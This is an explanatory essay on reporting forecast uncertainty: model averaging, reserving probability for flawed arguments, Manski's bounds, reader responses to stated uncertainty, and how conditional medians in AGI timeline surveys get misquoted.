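Dividing the second term by the total gives the index S, with the choice of model as the input X. For the chance of seal erosion at 31°F, Draper's two terms were 0.0338 and 0.0135, so the choice of model supplied about 29% of the variance. An analyst who picks one model sets the second term to zero, just as fixing growth gave growth a score of zero. Nobody had observed a joint at 31°F, but the single model in the earlier analysis implied about as much knowledge as three observations at that temperature. Averaging over models reduced this to about one observation.

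For the 1986 oil price, the variance was 895, of which 354 came from the choice of scenario, 363 from the choice of economic model and 178 from ordinary forecasting error. The working group hadn't estimated the typical size of this error, so Draper assumed it was about 25% of the forecast. Assuming 5% instead would have reduced the 178 to about 7.

Most of the 354 came from a single scenario, which combined a drop in OPEC's oil production with demand that responded little to price and put the price at $121 a barrel. Draper gave it a weight of only 4%, but his figures imply that it accounted for 63% of the variance between scenarios. The actual price was about $13. Draper's calculation correctly showed that the scenario mattered a great deal, but a large variance doesn't indicate whether the price will turn out higher or lower than expected.

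Draper concedes that data rarely determine the models' weights and that the right model may not be on the list. Even for ten yes-or-no observations, the set of all possible models has more than 1,000 dimensions, so forecasters have to give nearly all of them a weight of zero, which no later evidence can raise. He suggests adding models that are plausible and likely to give a different answer, and using hindcasts to adjust the weights. Forecasters should also publish each model's result and weight so that readers can substitute their own weights.

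The category "other" remains a problem. Draper doubts that anyone could have said, several years before the 1973 oil embargo, how much probability to set aside for it. Past errors give at least a rough guide to how much to widen a forecast. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared stated and actual uncertainty in physical measurements, national population projections and US energy projections, and described the large errors with an exponential distribution. An error of more than three stated standard deviations has a 0.3% chance under a bell curve, but a 5% chance under an exponential distribution that falls by a factor of e with each stated standard deviation.

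### Reserving probability for a flawed argument

The formula from Ord and colleagues deals with "other" directly by reserving some probability for a flaw in the whole argument. Suppose a report puts the chance of an event at 10%, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is seriously flawed. If the event would have a 30% chance in that case, the overall probability is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

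If it would have only a 2% chance, the overall probability is 8.4%. Doubt about an argument can therefore raise or lower a moderate forecast. When the stated probability is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt nearly always raises the forecast.

To estimate P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If a reader gives the theory a 99% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance given that theory, and the calculations a 98% chance of being correct, P(A) is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 87%. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved a model failure. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The coding mistake in the AI 2027 timelines model was a calculation error.

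Calculation errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospital staff got drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and another that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most of the errors in the papers were in rounding and copying, so 11% isn't the rate of wrong conclusions. But a long argument can go wrong at many steps. A safety case for an American particle collider had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the case's estimated risk of two in a billion a year.

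The weakness of the formula is P(X | not A), the probability of the event if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have little idea what value to give it. For extremely small risks, though, even a very rough value is enough to show that the stated figure isn't meaningful. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem for courts and cites a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a European collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster then had a one-in-a-billion chance, the total would be 10⁻¹³, which is still very small but 10²⁷ times the physicist's limit.

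Independent arguments can reduce the doubt, since all of them would have to fail. Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't necessarily raise the estimated risk. The American collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that its safety case was missing a correction for the selection effect that people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion a year, lower than the original.

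### Reporting bounds without weights

If nobody can estimate P(X | not A), a forecaster can let it take any value from 0 to 100%. In the example with a stated probability of 10% and a 20% chance of a flaw, the overall probability then lies between 8% and 28%. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach for problems where data and credible assumptions narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value.

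Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses missing data as an example. Suppose a survey asks households whether they flooded last year, 80% answer, and 30% of those say yes. If none of the households that didn't answer had flooded, the overall share would be 24%. If all of them had, it would be 44%. Analysts often assume that the missing answers resemble the others, which gives 30%, but households that flooded may have moved away and not answered. Surveying a million more households wouldn't narrow the range if a fifth of them still didn't answer. Large samples eliminate statistical imprecision, as Manski (2026) said in a speech accepting a Frontiers of Knowledge Award, but they don't solve this kind of problem.

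When rival models remain credible, the bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities they produce. The town with three floods in 300 years had a 26% chance of another within 30 years if the rate was constant, and a 59% chance if the river had changed. Any weighted average of the two lies between them. Japan's earthquake committee similarly published two ranges for the Nankai Trough without weighting them.

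A decision-maker can use bounds without first choosing weights. Suppose a flood would cost the town 30 million, and a barrier that prevents the damage costs 10 million. If the probability of a flood is 26%, the expected damage is 7.8 million, so building the barrier wastes 2.2 million. If it is 59%, the expected damage is 17.7 million, so not building the barrier wastes 7.7 million. Manski favours the minimax-regret rule, which chooses the option whose largest possible waste is smallest. Under this rule the town would build the barrier, because it would waste at most 2.2 million by building and up to 7.7 million by not building.

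In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls the econometrician Jerry Hausman objecting at a 1988 conference that clients need a single number. Manski replies that forecasters can keep a central figure if they must, but should print low and high figures with it. Others have objected that bounds can be too wide to be useful. Manski answers that stronger assumptions make results narrower but less credible, and that researchers should first show what they can conclude from weak assumptions and then how much each stronger one adds.

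Reporting bounds across models is a good way to show what an assumption contributes, but it gives a barely credible model as much influence as a well-supported one. Draper's models of the shuttle's seals give average chances of erosion from 5% to 97% if the model with no temperature effect is included. The data strongly support excluding that model, which narrows the range to 54% to 97%. Forecasters who report bounds still have to decide which models to admit, and they should say why they rejected the others. When the data clearly favour some models, a weighted average uses that evidence better. Bounds seem the better choice when the weights would be little more than guesses.

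### How readers respond to uncertainty

Manski calls the habit of giving exact predictions on weak foundations "incredible certitude". Its forms, he says, include contradictory predictions each made with full confidence, extrapolation from untenable assumptions, and exaggerated press reports. One of his main examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws would cost. In March 2017 it reported that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski proposes publishing a low and a high estimate, such as the values with a 10% and a 90% chance of exceeding the actual result.

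Manski reviewed the evidence and found little support, as a general rule, for the claim that the public can't cope with uncertainty, which forecasters often use to justify giving a single figure. This is because people differ widely in how they handle uncertainty. Some may dislike it, but that doesn't show that a range would lead most readers to worse decisions.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how stating the uncertainty in a number affects trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came when the researchers described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range.

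Ranges and probabilities can also improve decisions. In experiments Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported in 2012, participants managed a road company and decided whether to pay for salt before a possible freeze. Those who received uncertainty estimates with the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who received only a single temperature. Advice on whether to salt didn't help by itself, but participants did best when they received both the advice and the uncertainty estimates.

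These experiments are weaker evidence about how people respond to forecasts from rival models. Participants in the road experiments made many decisions and saw the results, which nobody can do with a 30-year forecast. The temperature range also comes from one forecaster, whereas two incompatible earthquake probabilities can look like a dispute between experts. In a 2020 review, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that numerical error ranges generally had neutral or positive effects on readers, but that disagreement among scientists often had negative ones. Forecasters who publish two figures should therefore explain which assumption causes the difference.

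### A condition lost in quotation

A forecast can also mislead when its summary omits a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median date, 2050, was conditional on that happening.

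The heading above these results gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, though a reader could easily take the heading to mean 50%.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
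| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Interpolating between these dates puts the overall 50% point at about 2057, seven years later than the quoted median.

The overall figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three panelists give chances of 95%, 80% and 20% that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, chances of 80%, 10% and 50% respectively that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 76%, 8% and 10%, with a median of 10%. An accurate figure requires multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

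Medians also hide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on the same panel, attributes about half of the total variation to uncertainty within each expert's forecast and about half to disagreement between experts. If the AGI dates had the same split, a range based only on a typical expert's uncertainty would need to be about 1.4 times as wide to include the disagreement.

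Survey questions can cause similar confusion. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter thanks the institute for revising its first report after an error in how it framed a question about panelists' future answers. Someone can be certain that 30% of a panel will call AI progress rapid without giving rapid progress a 30% chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that the institute's summary of another survey left out important detail from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it runs the superforecaster programme, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

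The wording of the target can affect a forecast even more than the condition. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, and calling both targets "human-level AI" would hide that difference.

### What to state beside the headline figure

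Suppose a forecast's headline figure is that AI systems will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month in spring 2028. A forecaster can show how such a figure depends on its assumptions by reporting it with the assumptions, the test each one has passed or failed, the figure under the strongest rival assumptions, and an observation that would change the forecast.

| What to state | For this forecast |
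|---|---|
| Assumptions | The horizon was about 12 hours in February 2026, doubles every 207 days, and means the same thing for much longer tasks. |
| Tests | Other reasonable analyses put the starting horizon as low as 5 h 20 min. The original 207-day trend line predicted about 2.6 hours for February 2026, less than a quarter of the measured horizon. Nobody has tested the third assumption on tasks of a working month. |
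| Strongest rival | A doubling time of 89 days, which gives January 2027. |
| Observation that would change it | A horizon of around 200 hours, instead of 40, in February 2027. |

The second row should include failures, and "not tested" is a useful entry. For a forecast based on expert opinion, the relevant test is the experts' record. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that benchmark results had outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts. These results are some reason to suspect that the experts' longer-term forecasts underestimate progress, but they can't show by how much.

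The rival should be the most credible model that gives a substantially different answer, even if the forecaster thinks it is less likely. A weak rival would make the headline look more secure than it is. The forecaster should not present the two dates as the limits of what could happen, because a trend that levels off might never reach a working month.

Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observations that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without help. A numerical threshold is easier to apply. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach about 41 hours a year later if it doubled every 207 days, and about 206 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Task selection could not easily explain a fivefold difference, but METR would need longer tasks to measure either horizon.
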